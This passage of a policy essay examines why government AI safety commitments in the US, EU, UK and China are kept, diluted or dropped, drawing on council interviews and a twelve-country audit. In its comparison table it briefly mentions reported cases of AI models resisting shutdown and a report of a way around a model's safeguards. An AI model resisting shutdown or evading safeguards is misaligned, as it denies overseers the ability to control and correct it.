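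The most useful evidence on causes concerns data protection. The same law applies to every council, but interviewees said that councils vary widely in how well they can carry out the risk assessments it requires. One said that best practice "is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". A binding law does not seem to be enough if councils lack the staff to comply with it. Some interviewees wanted councils to build capacity before the government made stricter AI rules binding.

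Caution can also increase risk. When managers were slow to approve a safe tool, staff were more likely to use an unsafe one. Staff at a council with a strict policy could therefore take more risks than staff at a neighboring council with a looser one. One interviewee said that "having an AI policy doesn't necessarily change what they do in practice".

Lyu and colleagues found many of their interviewees through existing contacts and describe the results as illustrative, not representative. They did not measure whether councils with more specialists had fewer incidents. Interviewees who work for councils also have an interest in asking for more money and staff. The paper also misstates at least one figure, first reporting that 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI, and later that 95% of local staff were using AI. The explanations are still believable because several people in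 different roles described the same problems, but the interviews don't show how common those problems are.

### The parallel audit of twelve countries

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) is much broader. EUROSAI is the association of Europe's national audit offices, and those of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part. Eight of these countries are in the EU, but the audit did not include the UK, the United States or China. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the auditors worked through more than 92 shared questions on subjects such as strategy, budgets, regulation and staff.

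The auditors concluded that strategies turn into action more effectively when someone is clearly responsible for the work, ministries coordinate and the goals are measurable. The advice is sensible, but the audit gives only weak evidence for it. About 90% of the responding countries had already put a specific authority in charge, so there were hardly any strategies without one for comparison. The audit also did not calculate how many promises each country had kept. Eight audit offices named governance and management as crucial to a strategy's success, more than named any other factor, but auditors are likely to favour that answer.

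Every country reported a shortage of AI experts, so the shortage alone cannot explain why some did better than others. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, which makes it hard to tell whether a country had funded its safety promises.

The gaps between ownership and practice are more informative:

| What the country had | Share of responding countries |
|---|---|
| A body responsible for AI regulation | 100% |
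| Guidance on ethical problems such as bias and privacy | 75% |
| Published guidelines on AI regulation | 50% |
| A mandatory bias audit before public bodies deploy AI | 22% |

Only eight to ten countries answered most of these questions, so 22% is two countries out of nine. Even so, naming a responsible body was evidently much easier than making developers test their systems. Commitments may need a responsible body to be carried out, but in these countries having one was not enough.

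### Seven explanations compared

The four main jurisdictions offer at least one case for each common explanation and at least one against it.

| Explanation | A case it explains | A case it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Trump could end the 2023 reporting duty at once because it rested on an executive order | US agencies met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act |
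| Clear ownership | No institution had to ensure consistent use of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and auditors could not establish that they worked | OMB alone was responsible for the US memorandum on buying and using AI, which came more than two years late |
| Staff and expertise | British councils apply the same data protection law unevenly | China has skilled testers of dangerous abilities, but no rule makes developers use them |
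| Competition for growth | British ministers asked regulators for annual reports on innovation but not on safety | EU lawmakers added a ban on "nudifier" apps to a law meant to reduce burdens |
| Change of government | The US reporting duty ended on Trump's first day back in office | The British government weakened its own promise to legislate on the most powerful models |
| Outside standards bodies | The EU postponed its high-risk rules while the standards were late | The same amendments weakened companies' duty to train staff, which needed no standard |
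| Shocks | The US restricted Anthropic's newest models after a report of a way around their safeguards | China has no finished standard on loss of control, despite officially cited cases of models resisting shutdown |

The US reporting duty appears twice because two explanations fit it equally well. A new president wanted to end it, and it rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. Neither would have been enough without the other, because Biden had no wish to revoke his own order and Trump could not have repealed an act of Congress by himself.

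Making a commitment legally binding seems to protect it more from sudden reversal than from delay or neglect. Congress can order an agency to publish a memorandum but can't ensure that it does so on time. Trump's officials kept most of Biden's minimum practices for government AI, so a change of government also explains less about whether commitments survive than the events of January 2025 suggest. Those practices apply to agencies, so companies had less reason to lobby against them.

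I find competition for growth the most overused of these explanations. All four governments wanted growth when they made their safety promises, and China's 2017 plan included numerical targets for it. Competition for growth can explain why a promise weakened in one year and not another only if the desire for growth became stronger. This may well have happened in Washington and Brussels in 2025. But anyone can attribute almost any weaker rule to growth after the event, so the claim needs separate evidence, such as a minister changing position after meeting a company.

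Shocks seem to influence which harms governments act on. After models became much better at hacking, the American government built its new process around cyberattacks and left out discrimination. Governments also need an institution that can respond to the shock. The Commerce Department already had export controls, while TC260 would first have to develop a reliable test for loss of control.

### When a weaker commitment is a correction

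One objection to counting weakened commitments is that some of them should have been weakened. Officials write strategies before they know much about how the technology will develop, so carrying out every commitment regardless would be foolish. In their introduction to a handbook on policy implementation, Sager, Mavrot and Keiser describe ending or adapting a policy as an ordinary last stage that follows when the problem is solved or people come to understand it differently.

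"Diluted" and "dropped" describe what happened to a commitment, not whether the decision was wise. A sound correction can therefore still count as diluted. It is a correction if the change serves the original purpose at least as well as before, or if the original problem no longer exists. Four questions help to tell:

- Did the government give a reason that outsiders can check?
- Is the reason about the harm and how well the rule prevents it, or only about politics and cost?
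- Does the change go further than the reason requires?
- Does anything else still protect the same people?

The Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive does badly on these questions, because the official reason was political and nothing else fully protects the same people. The delay to the high-risk rules does better, because anyone could check that the standards were late. But the lasting exemption for systems that reach the market during the delay was not needed to deal with the missing standards, so the delay was only partly a correction.

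The American rules on powerful models show how one change can improve a safety commitment in some ways and weaken it in others. Biden's order covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold, so testing what a model can do, as the June 2026 order does for cyberattacks, is arguably an improvement. But the 2026 order also makes participation voluntary and leaves out biological weapons, and better tests don't justify either change.

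Some changes can't be judged as corrections or weakenings without evidence that nobody has published. For instance, Chinese regulators decided that companies should alert a suicidal user's guardian or emergency contact instead of having a human take over from an AI companion. This could be a correction, because a relative may help more than a company employee, or it could be a cheaper duty that saves fewer lives. To find out, regulators would need to compare what happened to users under each approach.

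A government that changes a safety commitment should have to show that the change is a correction, because it has the records and chose to make the commitment. A review date would help, since officials who expect the change to work should be willing to check whether it did.

### Why four cases cannot separate the causes

Even if each of the seven explanations were either present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and four jurisdictions can cover at most four of them. The jurisdictions also differ in size, wealth, courts, political system and number of advanced AI companies, any of which might matter more than the seven explanations.

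Treating the dozens of commitments as separate cases repeats the mistake in the approval calculation, because they are not independent. One election changed the prospects of nearly every American promise at once, so ten promises abandoned after January 2025 are not ten separate tests of how a change of government affects commitments. Outcomes are also harder to establish in China, and leaving out every commitment whose outcome can't be verified would bias the comparison towards governments that publish more.

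Comparisons within one jurisdiction are more useful because they hold some factors constant. The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept the dates for its rules on general-purpose models. This is evidence for the explanation about standards bodies, although the two sets of rules also differ in how many companies they cover and who enforces them.

The April 2026 deadline for American agencies may offer the best opportunity to test the effect of staffing. The agencies had the same president, memorandum and deadline, but very different numbers of AI specialists. A researcher could check whether agencies with more specialists completed more of the required practices, after allowing for how many high-impact systems each one had. Departments that published no updated inventory would be hard to interpret, because a shortage of staff could explain the omission as easily as a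 wish to hide something. The result would apply only to staffing, since comparing agencies under one president cannot show what happens when the president changes.
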